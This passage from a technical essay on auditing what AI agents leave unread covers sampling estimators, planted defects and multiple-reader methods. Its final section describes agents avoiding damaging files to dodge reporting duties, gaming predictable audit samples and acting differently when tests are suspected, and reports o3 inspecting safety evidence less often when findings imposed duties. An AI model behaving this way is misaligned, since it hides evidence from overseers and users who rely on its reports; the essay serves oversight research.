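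Real reviews show the same gap. Forrest quotes a June 2026 working paper by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion sample put recall at 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. An expert judged the random sample without knowing how the review had classified each document. In two recent American cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, the courts rejected proposals to rely on an elusion sample alone and also required samples of the documents that people had read.

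Forrest has advised plaintiffs in large cases, including these two, and plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests. But Ahmadia and four colleagues also recommend a random sample of the whole collection as the default, and three of the five work for Relativity, which sells review software.

### Text that surfaced but that the agent ignored

The same correction applies to agents. In the worked example, the agent surfaced 2,000 items and reported 180. An elusion sample contains none of the 1,820 items that the agent saw and passed over.

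If the auditor samples 455 of the 1,820, a quarter of them, and finds nine that are relevant, that suggests 36 in all. This figure is realistic because the agent would then have reported 83% of the relevant items it saw, about the rate at which the agents in OverclaimBench reported planted defects they had read. If the auditor also checks all 180 reported items and finds that nine are not relevant, recall is 171/(171 + 36 + 196), or 42%, rather than 48%.

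Keeping the groups separate also distinguishes failures of search from failures of judgement. Better search terms or more reading could fix the 196 unread items, but more reading would not fix the 36 ignored ones.

If a search showed the agent only 200 tokens of a 5,000-token report, the remaining 4,800 belong with the unread text, and the same rule applies to any item the agent read only in part. Otherwise, nobody would sample the later pages of files that the agent opened and left early.

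### One bad file among 240

Random sampling is a poor way to find single items, though it estimates rates well. Suppose an agent left 240 files unread and exactly one contains a serious error. A random sample of *n* files includes the bad one with probability *n*/240, so the auditor has to read 228 files for a 95% chance of including it. If three files are bad, the auditor has to read 151 for the same chance of including at least one.

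A cleverer procedure would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of unread items that any audit has to inspect, even if it chooses each item based on what it found in the previous ones and has checked everything the agent read. An audit that always clears a clean set and misses a single bad file among 240 at most 5% of the time has to read at least 228 files on average when the set is clean. The limit applies to audits whose guarantee holds wherever the bad file is. An auditor who suspects the files from one contractor should read those first, but the result then depends on whether the suspicion is right.

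A sample of the contracts in a folder can show that a type of clause is rare, but showing that the clause is absent requires sampling nearly the whole folder.

### Sampling some parts more heavily

An auditor who knows something about the unread items can use it to get more out of the same amount of reading. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the unread items into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If stratum *s* has *N*ₛ items and the auditor finds *k*ₛ relevant among the *n*ₛ sampled, the estimate is:

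missed items = Σ *N*ₛ × *k*ₛ/*n*ₛ

File type is an obvious way to divide the items, particularly if the agent skipped a whole type. Suppose the 98,000 unread items include 500 machine logs. A simple random sample of 1,500 would contain about eight of them, which is too few to support conclusions about logs. If logs are a separate stratum, the auditor can decide to read 150 of them.

Another way is to score every unread item by how closely it matches the question, using a search program. Suppose 8,000 items have a high score and 90,000 a low one, and the auditor splits the 1,500 readings between them:

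| Stratum | Unread items | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 8,000 | 600 | 12 | 160 |
| Low score | 90,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the high-scoring items is now based on 12 relevant items, and its 95% range is about 80 to 280. The estimated recall is 180/340, or 53%. But by the rule of three, the low-scoring stratum could still hold up to 300 relevant items, which would reduce recall to 28%. That possibility deserves attention because a search program gives low scores to reports with unfamiliar wording, such as the "infusor" that "cut out", and the agent's own searches miss those too. An auditor who sampled only the high-scoring items would learn nothing about these reports.

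The auditor can also give each item its own chance of selection, then weight each relevant item in the sample by one divided by that chance. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. If the sample contains four relevant items that each had a 10% chance of selection and one that had a 1% chance, the estimate is 4 × 10 + 1 × 100, or 140 missed items. The stratified formula is a special case in which every item in a stratum has the same weight, *N*ₛ/*n*ₛ.

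In this example, a single item accounts for 100 of the 140. Items with a very small chance of selection make the estimate unstable, so the auditor should set a minimum chance. Items with no chance of selection are a worse problem, because the estimate then leaves out everything like them. Hidden or ignored files have no chance of selection if they are missing from the auditor's inventory.

Yang and colleagues describe two alternatives that need less extra reading. One is to build random selection into the search itself, so that some of what the searcher reads also serves as a sample. An agent could, say, pick every tenth file it opens at random and the rest by its own judgement. This makes the search less efficient. The other is to have a model estimate the probability that each unread document is relevant, and then add up the probabilities. This requires no extra judgements, but it assumes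 that 20% of the documents given a 20% chance of being relevant really are. Yang and colleagues say that such assumptions rarely hold exactly. The estimate is also likely to be least accurate for documents unlike any the model has seen.

### Testing again until the result is good

An overseer will accept some bad searches by luck if they send the agent back to read more whenever a sample shows that it missed too much, and keep retesting until it passes.

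*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains the problem with a common rule for stopping a review. Before the review starts, someone draws a random sample of documents and identifies the relevant ones. During the review, the team repeatedly checks what share of these it has found and stops the first time the share reaches the target. By chance, the share is sometimes above the true recall and sometimes below it, and the rule tends to stop the review when the share is above.

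In the simplest case, every document is relevant and the target is to find 50% of them. With a sample of ten, the review stops when it reaches the fifth sampled document. On average, it has found only about 45% of the collection by that point. For a large collection and a sample of *n* documents, the average is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)), so the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows.

The problem remains even if the overseer draws a new sample each time. Suppose the agent in the worked example has missed 196 items and finds none of them however often the overseer sends it back. Each new sample of 1,500 has about a 5% chance of containing nothing relevant. If the overseer accepts the work the first time a sample contains nothing relevant, the chance of accepting it within ten rounds is about 40%.

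One remedy is to set the maximum number of rounds in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With up to three rounds and a total error of 5%, each test can have an error of at most 1.7%. A sample with nothing relevant in it then has to be about 37% larger to support the same conclusion.

Lewis and colleagues propose another remedy, which sets a stricter stopping point from the start. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, a team with 14 relevant documents in its sample has to continue until it has found all 14. If the review had found less than 80% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found every one of the 14 would be below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. With a larger sample, the team can stop before it has found them all:

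| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review has to find before stopping |
|---|---|
| 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 158 | 135 |

Under this rule, the auditor in the worked example would have to read about 3,700 random items to get 14 relevant ones and about 13,000 to get 50, because fewer than 0.4% of the items are relevant. The auditor also has to draw the sample before the agent starts and keep it secret throughout, because an agent that found the list could meet the target by reading those items first.

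An auditor can still learn from a failed test. If all three relevant reports in the sample use the word "infusor", a search for that word will probably find many of the others. But the auditor can't then test the new search on the same sample, because that sample was used to design it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari insist on a fresh sample for this reason.

### Drawing the sample and reading it

For a single test at the end of a run, the auditor waits until the agent has finished, uses the transcript to list the items the agent left unread, and freezes that list. The auditor chooses the random seed, the number that determines which items the program picks, only after freezing the list. The seed should come from something the agent could not have predicted, such as dice rolled after the run. If an agent could predict the draw, it could make sure that the sampled items were harmless.

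The agent should not draw the sample or calculate the estimate itself. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that had to use small samples to estimate how many valuable documents several sources contained. It drew the samples and judged the documents, and its arithmetic was correct. But the total also depended on the size of each source, which the agent had not measured. It named a method for estimating the size but never ran it. Its answer looked like the result of a complete statistical procedure, although one of the numbers was not based on any observation.

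The formulas also assume that whoever reads the sample makes no mistakes. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Let *a* be the share of relevant items that the reader recognises and *b* the share of irrelevant items that the reader wrongly marks as relevant. If the true elusion is *p*, the reader will on average mark a share *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) of the sample. Solving for *p* gives:

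true elusion = (observed elusion − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

The reader found three relevant items in a sample of 1,500. If the reader recognises 83% of relevant items and raises no false alarms, this implies a true elusion of 0.24%, which means 236 missed items and a recall of 43%. If the reader recognises only half, recall is 31%.

False alarms matter even more when relevant items are rare. A reader who wrongly marks one irrelevant item in 500 will mark about three in a sample of 1,500 even if the agent missed nothing. Someone else should therefore check every item the reader marks, which takes little time when there are only a few. It is harder to find out how many relevant items the reader overlooks, but the auditor can mix in items already known to be relevant and count how many the reader misses.

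The reader should not know which items the agent rejected or never opened, because people who expect to find nothing tend to find less. One way to hide this is to shuffle the samples from all the groups together. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which the reader sees the original classification and can change their mind, with a record of every change. If the reader is a language model, it should preferably be a different model from the agent's. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things, which would make the estimated recall too high.

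### Use on agents so far

No published study appears to have estimated recall from a random sample of the text an agent left unread. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari come closest in theory. They apply their results to systems that retrieve passages for a language model to answer from, where a passage that is not retrieved cannot support the answer, but they do not test this on a real system. Ahmadia and colleagues give detailed advice on using language models to classify legal documents, but those models process every document, so their errors come from misjudging documents rather than leaving them unread.

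In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening methods, some human and some using language models, sorted the titles and abstracts of research papers. All four rejected the same 209 records, so nobody read those papers in full. A later run with GPT-5.4 selected 13 of them. The researchers rechecked these and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant, but they could not rule out the other two without reading the papers. Because a model chose the 13, we can't tell from them how many of the remaining 196 are relevant. A random sample of the 209 could have given an estimate.

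The main expense is the human work of deciding what counts as relevant, checking the items the model marks and measuring how many it overlooks. The cost of reading is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If the 100,000 items were as long as the hospital reports, a sample of 1,500 would be about a million tokens. Claude Fable 5 could read that for about $10 at the price quoted earlier, plus the cost of its answers.

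## Planted defects and second readers

Random sampling works poorly when the evidence is rare, because an auditor may have to read nearly everything to find one bad file. Two older methods test the agent's search instead. The auditor can plant known defects in the input and count how many the agent finds, or have a second reader search the same input separately and compare the two lists of findings. For rare items, both methods take much less work than sampling, but each depends on an assumption that the auditor can only partly check.

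### Estimating from planted defects

Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, credits the first design, called error seeding, to Mills, who proposed it for testing computer programs. Suppose the auditor plants *S* defects, and the agent finds *s* of them along with *F* real ones. If the agent finds real defects at the same rate as planted ones, then:

real defects in the input = *F* × *S*/*s*

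Suppose an auditor adds 20 invented pump failures to a copy of the 3,000 hospital incident reports, and the agent reports 15 of them along with 12 real failures. The agent found three quarters of the invented failures, so it probably found about three quarters of the real ones too. That would put the total number of real failures at about 16, of which the agent missed about four.

This estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is 51% to 91%, so there could be from 13 to 24 real failures. Farr repeats Schick and Wolverton's warning that the estimate is close to unbiased only if readers find more than 20 planted defects on average.

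If the agent finds no real defects, the formula gives zero, but the share of planted defects it finds still estimates *rd*, the detection rate in the earlier formula for how much evidence "nothing found" provides. The auditor can calculate this share without a transcript, though a transcript would show whether the agent overlooked the five planted defects it missed or never opened them.

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives a related formula for the claim that an input contains at most *k* real defects. If testers continue until they have found all *S* planted defects, and have found no more than *k* real ones by then, their confidence in the claim is:

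*S* / (*S* + *k* + 1)

Suppose there were *k* + 1 real defects and *S* planted ones, and the testers were equally likely to find them in any order. They would find all the planted defects before the last real one only if the last defect found was real, which has probability (*k* + 1)/(*S* + *k* + 1). When *k* = 0, finding all 19 of 19 planted defects and no real ones gives 95% confidence that there are no real defects. Random sampling needs 228 of 240 files for similar confidence that none is bad. The saving comes entirely from assuming that planted and real defects are equally easy to find.

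### How planted defects mislead

Testing an agent with planted defects assumes that they are as hard to find as the real ones. Farr calls this an "impossible assumption to check", especially late in a project, when people have fixed the easy errors and only subtle ones remain. If the planted defects are easier to find, the agent looks more thorough than it is.

The detection rate an auditor measures can depend on which kinds of defects are planted. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a language model found 11 of the 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts. It found five of the six errors in naming reporting frameworks (83%), but only one of the nine breaches of style conventions (11%).

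Very easy defects also hide differences between readers. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), a model found nearly all the defects planted in small argument diagrams, so those defects could not show whether the model was worse than a rule-based program. The difference appeared on correct diagrams, where the model wrongly objected to 11 of 112.

Invented reports that share wording are a particular problem with agents that search. If all 20 contain the phrase "pump failure", one search finds them all. The auditor then has a test of one search term, not 20 independent tests, and learns nothing about whether the agent would find real reports that say the "infusor" had "cut out".

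Planted defects can also be easy to spot because they look artificial. The files may have newer dates than the surrounding files, or the text may be tidier than what hospital staff write. An agent that notices this can find the planted defects without getting any better at finding real ones.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may read everything more carefully. The estimate for that run could still be right, but the detection rate would not apply to ordinary runs. The agent might also dismiss a planted defect as fake and leave it out of its report, which would make the detection rate too low. The auditor should search the transcript for remarks suggesting that the agent suspected a test or thought a defect was fake.

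Planting too many defects in one file can make a model worse at detecting them. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of planted vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 46% in files with nine. An auditor who needs many planted defects should therefore spread them over many files.

### Checking a planted defect before use

An auditor can catch many of these problems in advance:

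1. Start from a real defect where possible. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes experiments by Briand and colleagues, who put 15 to 29 defects back into each of four requirements documents. The defects had arisen when people wrote the documents or had come to light later in development.
2. Ask a second person to confirm that it is a defect and that the text contains enough to recognise it.
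3. Run the searches an agent would probably try. If one of them returns most of the planted defects, reword some.
4. Show someone pairs of passages, one with a real defect and one with a planted one, and ask which is planted. A judge who is guessing has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of 20 pairs right, so a score that high means that the planted defects look artificial.
5. Compare the dates, names, formatting and version history of the altered files with those of their neighbours.
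6. Give another reader a mix of planted defects and known real ones. If it finds nearly all the planted ones but only half of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy.

The auditor should plant defects at random among the places where a real defect could occur. Defects near the start of a file would favour an agent that reads only the first pages. The auditor has to keep a list of the planted defects and remove them from the agent's findings, or the user may act on a pump failure that never happened.

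### Two readers and their overlap

Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (Rudner, 1977) applies the method to two people who debug a program separately. The errors they both find correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

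Suppose one reader finds 40 problems, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reader found 24 of the first reader's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the problems, its 30 imply a total of 50. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the readers found 46 different problems. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives an estimated total of (41 × 31)/25 − 1, or 49.8, so about four remain unseen. With the variance formula in Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, the 95% range for the total is roughly 46 to 55, so as many as nine could be unseen.

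The auditor has to decide which findings describe the same failure. If the readers describe some failures so differently that the auditor recognises only 20 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 50 to 60. Wrongly treating two different failures as one lowers the estimate.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an agent had taken, and simulated the loss of records. In one environment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 95% of cases when he matched records across the logs by exact identifiers, but in only 40% when he matched them by what the action did. Findings in a report rarely have identifiers, so an auditor should compare them by file and passage, not by description.

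### Shared blind spots

The formula also assumes that the two readers' misses are unrelated. Suppose there are 100 problems and each reader finds 70. If their misses are unrelated, they will have about 49 findings in common, and the formula correctly gives 100. But if both tend to miss the same problems, they may have 60 in common. Together they have found 80, and the formula gives about 82, so the auditor concludes that about two problems remain when there are 20.

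Rudner explains that if some errors are easier for every reader to find, the method in effect counts only those errors. The two lists cannot show whether this has happened, because a large overlap could mean either that the readers found almost everything or that they missed the same errors. Theodoro found the same problem with logs. In one test, when all the logs of a session shared a loss rate, the interval contained the true number in only 19% of cases, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

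Two runs of the same model are likely to share many blind spots. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had models look for vulnerabilities in ten small JavaScript projects, with five identical runs for each model and effort setting. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the same 25 vulnerabilities from the reference list in every run. Comparing any two of these runs gives an estimated total of 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, as if the model had missed nothing, but its recall was 68%. The reference list comes from a scanner that the researchers' company sells, so some of the apparent misses may not be real vulnerabilities.

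Using different models helps, but their errors are still correlated. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems. Between pairs of models, the correlation in getting a problem right ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. The example with 60 shared findings falls within that range, with a correlation of about 0.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same provider or architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even across providers, so the problem could grow as models improve. These studies used questions with fixed answers, and the correlations could be higher or lower for agents that choose what to read.

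An auditor should combine all the readers' findings instead of taking a majority vote, which discards anything only one reader noticed. That may be the rare item the auditor is looking for. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Keeping every finding does mean checking more false alarms.

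### Chao's estimator for several readers

With three or more readers, an auditor can use how often they found each item. If they found many items only once and few of them twice, there are probably many more that nobody found. Let *n* be the number of different items found, *f*₁ the number that exactly one reader found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. Chao's estimator is:

*N* = *n* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

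The formula follows from a model in which the number of readers who find an item has a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Of *N* items, the expected numbers found by zero, one and two readers are *N*e^(−λ), *N*λe^(−λ) and *N*λ²e^(−λ)/2. Dividing the square of the second by twice the third gives *N*e^(−λ), the expected number that nobody found. If some items are harder to find than others, the formula gives only a lower bound on the total.

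Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested the estimator as a rule for when to stop reading documents. Their five "readers" were four machine-learning programs that ranked documents in different ways and one that picked documents at random. A person judged each document they proposed. One example collection had 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. After 500 judgements, the programs had found 92 of the relevant documents, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The estimated total of relevant documents was 92 + 40²/66, or 116, with a 95% range of 103 to 145.

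They then ran 2,820 simulated reviews on 94 collections. With a recall target of 95%, the cautious version of the rule used the top of the range as the total.

| Stopping rule | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, top of the range | 95.9% | 70% | 40% |
| Chao, best estimate | 84% | 10% | 23% |
| Budget method | 97.0% | 76% | 35% |

Average recall met the target under the cautious rule, but three runs in ten fell short. The Budget method, a rule of thumb that does not estimate the total, did slightly better with less reading. All four ranking programs worked from the same word counts, so they may have shared a blind spot.

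Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) later questioned whether recall is the right target. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, they stop a review once the evidence settles a question, such as whether a medical test detects at least 75% of cases. Their better rule found only 42% of the relevant studies for questions of this kind, but its conclusion agreed with the full evidence 93% of the time. They did not test Chao's estimator. Their approach suits questions about an average, but not a search for the one document that changes the answer.

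False alarms can greatly inflate Chao's estimate. In the experiment by Tal and colleagues, the models also made 161 different reports that matched nothing on the reference list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 24 in two. From those counts, Chao's formula would predict another 133 that no run reported, although many of the 161 were probably false alarms. The auditor should therefore check each finding before counting it.

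### Making readers less alike

The easiest change is to use a different model as the second reader, and auditors can choose one by testing how differently the models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and measured similarity by how well the answers compressed together. Groups of five dissimilar models gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. They did not test agents.

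A second reader that is not a language model may differ even more. In one of Tal and colleagues' projects, all 25 model runs reported a database vulnerability that the scanner missed and that the researchers think is real. In the same project, the best-scoring model missed, in all five runs, every known flaw that could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

If one reader cannot search and has to read every chunk, it does not depend on guessed search terms. At the Claude Fable 5 price quoted earlier, reading all two million tokens of the hospital reports costs about $20, plus the cost of the model's answers.

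**Reading chunks in random order** prevents both readers from neglecting the same late pages. If the second reader stops after a random fifth of the chunks, those chunks are also a random sample. Doerfler and colleagues point out that the two readers' lists of problems are then independent by design, however biased the first list is. Suppose the first reader found 40 problems and the second finds ten in its fifth, two of them new. This suggests that the first reader missed about ten problems in the whole input, for a total of 50. But this method is another form of elusion sampling and has the same limits.

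Different starting points reduce the effect of first impressions. One agent could begin with the machine logs and the other with the incident reports. They should not see each other's notes, because a shared hint would increase the overlap.

The estimate can also fail when readers are too different. Rudner describes readers who are "fishing in different waters", so their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high. If one reader concentrates on logs and the other on reports, the 24 shared findings might fall to ten, which would raise the estimate from 50 to 120. An auditor may prefer this error to an underestimate, since it leads to more reading instead of false reassurance.

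Planted defects can show how often two readers miss the same problems. Suppose the auditor plants 20 defects, and the readers who found 40 and 30 real problems find 16 and 12 of them. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss one or two of the 20. If they both miss the same four, they have found 80% of the planted defects between them. At that rate, the 46 real problems they found would be part of a total of about 58, leaving about 12 unseen instead of the four expected if their misses were unrelated. This correction is rough with only 20 planted defects, but the auditor could not have detected the shared misses from the two lists alone.

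### Which design answers which question

| | Planted defects | Two or more readers |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | writing and checking realistic defects | another reading, then matching and checking the findings |
| Assumption | planted defects are as easy to find as real ones | the readers' misses are unrelated |
| Usual error | too few missed problems, if planted defects are too easy | too few missed problems, if readers share blind spots |
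| If nobody finds a real problem | still estimates the detection rate | gives no estimate |
| Question it suits | Would the agent have found a problem of this kind? | About how many problems of the kinds these readers notice remain? |

Planted defects and second readers can both fail without any sign in the results, so neither gives the kind of guarantee that a random sample does. Planted defects are better when an agent reports finding nothing and the auditor can say what a problem would look like. A second reader is more useful for an open question, because it may find a problem that the auditor never thought to plant.

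Farr objected in 1983 that few organisations could afford two testing teams. A second agent now costs far less than a second team, and most of the remaining expense is paying people to check what it finds.

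## Whether an agent can hide evidence by not looking

Suppose two agents review the same hospital case file, and neither opens a document called `disciplinary_hearing_notes.txt`. One skips it to save tokens. The other skips it because the name suggests that the notes describe misconduct, which it would have to report. If neither agent writes down its reasons, the two transcripts are identical. An auditor can see that the document went unread, but not whether the agent was hiding something.

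### Four reasons to leave a file closed

| Reason | What keeps the file closed | What would get the agent to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | the agent expects the contents to be worth less than the cost of reading them | cheaper reading |
| Incapacity | the agent cannot open the file, or does not understand what the name implies | permission, a working tool or a better model |
| Indifference | the contents have no bearing on what the agent is trying to achieve | an instruction that makes them matter |
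| Avoidance | reading would have a consequence that the agent is better off without, such as a duty to report | removing the consequence, or a name that gives no warning of it |

A larger budget solves the problem if an agent skips a file to save resources, but not if it skips the file to avoid seeing the contents. To tell these reasons apart, an auditor has to run the agent many times and change one thing at a time, while keeping the file's length and the resources needed to read it fixed.

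One test is to rename the file of disciplinary hearing notes to `ward_meeting_notes.txt` in half of the runs. An agent that is only saving effort may also react to the change, because names hint at whether a file is worth opening. But an agent looking for problems should be more likely to open notes of a disciplinary hearing than notes of a ward meeting. If it opens the file less often under the hearing name, saving effort is a poor explanation.

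A cleaner test is to change what follows from reading the file. The auditor keeps the file's name the same but, in half of the runs, tells the agent that it must report any misconduct it finds to a regulator. This duty makes the contents more important, so a careful agent should open the file at least as often as it does without the duty. If it opens the file less often, the likely reason is avoidance. If the duty lowers the rate of opening from 70% to 50%, the auditor needs about 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

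The transcript of a single run can sometimes rule out avoidance. An agent can avoid a file only if it has some indication of what the file contains. If no file listing, search result or other document mentioned the hearing notes, the agent did not know there was anything to avoid.

### Wilful blindness in US law

Courts have long had to decide when a person who chose not to know something should be treated as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out two conditions in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers:

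1. The defendant believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Supreme Court wanted a stricter standard than recklessness or negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of it but did not. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, but the Supreme Court rejected that test because it did not require any active effort to stay ignorant.

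The defendant, Pentalpha, lost anyway. It had bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it had copied the design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote an opinion that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

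The law applies to people and companies, but the two conditions can guide what an auditor looks for in a transcript. An agent that sees the name of the hearing notes and never opens them has taken no action, so it would probably not meet the second condition. An agent that sees the name and then excludes the file from its next search, or gives its subagents every file except that one, has taken an action that appears in the transcript. The first condition is harder to establish because it concerns belief. The agent's written reasoning may contain evidence of that belief, but agents can leave out what influenced them.

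Pentalpha's lawyer also illustrates a risk that doesn't depend on the agent's motives. A company can leave a folder out of the files it gives an agent and then pass on the agent's clean report. The report could be honest, and nothing in the transcript would show the omission, just as nothing would if permissions had hidden the folder.

### People who choose not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) shows that people avoid information even when it is free. In its experiment, one player, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and a second player $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% chose B.

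In another version, dictators could see that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the other player would get. There was an even chance that the other player's amounts were the same as in the open version or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could find out by clicking a button, at no cost. Of the 32 dictators, 44% did not click. Among the 16 for whom the other player's amounts were not swapped, only 38% chose B.

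Anyone could click the button for free, so neither cost nor inability explains why so many people didn't. Indifference to the other player explains only part of the result, because indifferent people would also have chosen A in the open version, where only 26% did. The rest of the result suggests that some people would have shared equally if they had known, but avoided finding out so that they could take the extra dollar. The groups were small, but Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding in a double-blind version that controlled for other explanations.

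### When silence counts as bad news

An auditor might hope to catch concealment by treating an agent's silence as evidence. Economists have worked out when this is justified. Suppose a safety test has a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and an agent can either show the auditor the score or say nothing. The argument has five premises:

1. The auditor knows that the agent has the score.
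2. The agent can withhold the score but cannot fake it.
3. Showing it costs the agent nothing.
4. The agent does better the higher the auditor thinks the score is.
5. The auditor judges a silent agent by the average score of all the agents that would stay silent.

If every agent stayed silent, the auditor would assume a score of 50, so every agent above 50 would do better to show its score. Only agents between 0 and 50 would then stay silent, and the auditor would assume 25 for them. Agents above 25 would then show their scores too. This repeats until only an agent with a score of zero has nothing to gain by showing it, so the auditor can treat silence as a score of zero. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both presented versions of this argument in 1981.

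In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the first premise and assumed that the agent has the score only with probability *q*. He showed that an agent with a bad score can then stay silent and pass for one that never saw it, because an agent without the score cannot prove that it has nothing to show.

There is a cutoff, *t*, below which agents stay silent. At the cutoff, an agent does equally well by showing its score or by letting the auditor assume the average for silent agents. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, that gives:

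*t* = ((1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2) / ((1 − *q*) + *qt*)

The top of the fraction adds up the agents that have no score, whose average is 1/2, and those with a score below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. The bottom is the share of agents that are silent. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

| Chance that the agent has the score | Scores it can hide, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
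| 99% | below 9 |
| 90% | below 24 |
| 50% | below 41 |
| 10% | below 49 |

The cutoff is also the score the auditor assumes when the agent is silent. At 10%, the cutoff is 49, close to the 50 the auditor would have assumed before the review.

Selective reading puts an auditor near the bottom of this table. If the auditor knows only that the agent read about 10% of the input, the chance that the agent knows the contents of any given file is about 10%. An agent that did read a damaging file can leave it out of its report, and the omission looks like ordinary incomplete coverage. An agent that claims to have read more than it did cannot plead ignorance of the files it says it read.

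### What an outside record changes

If the agent cannot alter the transcript, the auditor can check whether each file's text surfaced instead of relying on *q*. If the text did surface, the auditor knows that the agent had it, so the first premise holds again. The auditor can also open the file and compare it with the report, and so doesn't need to infer anything from the agent's silence.

An agent's silence about a damaging fact it read does not prove concealment, because the agent may have overlooked it. In OverclaimBench, agents overlooked about one in six of the planted defects they read. To show concealment, an auditor would need to find that an agent omits damaging facts more often than harmless ones that are just as easy to notice.

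The record also gives an agent that wants to conceal something a reason to do it earlier, when choosing which files to open, because it has nothing to withhold from a file it never opens. How much it can hide this way depends on how well it can guess what files contain without opening them. Suppose 12 of 240 files contain damaging evidence, and an agent skips the 24 files with the most worrying names, which include nine of the 12. It opens 90% of the files but can find at most three of the damaging ones. If it had skipped 24 files at random, it would have missed about one.

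Skipping files this way also concentrates the evidence in the unread files. An auditor who reads five of the 24 skipped files at random has a 93% chance of opening at least one of the nine damaging ones. If the agent had skipped files at random, the auditor would be far less likely to find a damaging file by reading five.

The auditor can also apply the disclosure argument to an agent's choice of which files to open. If an agent saw a file's name, could have read the file easily and had budget left, the auditor can assume the unopened file contains unfavorable evidence until someone reads it. This works for a few short files with descriptive names, but not for 2,900 unread reports. No agent could have read them all within its budget, so leaving most of them closed is not evidence of its motives.

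Another option is to replace every file name with a code before the run, so that names cannot warn the agent about what the files contain. The agent then cannot avoid files by name, but it also cannot use names to find relevant ones.

### Experiments in which reading has consequences

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is the closest test of avoidance in agents. Four models had to decide whether to launch an AI system, such as an assistant for sorting emergency patients. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled or delayed launch earned nothing. Before launching, the model could inspect safety evidence or skip it.

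In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. These rates depended heavily on how serious the possible problem was. For o3, the rate rose from 15% when the problem was negligible to 89% when it was severe. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed no model's rate by more than 21 percentage points.

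A second experiment varied the effort of reading separately from its consequences, as the tests above require. In some versions, a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch, which might delay or cancel the project. The table shows how often each model inspected the evidence, in percent.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to read, no duty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
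| Free to read, duty to fix problems, possible cancellation | 100 | 40 | 100 | 90 |
| Costs 60 points to read, no duty | 33 | 18 | 72 | 32 |

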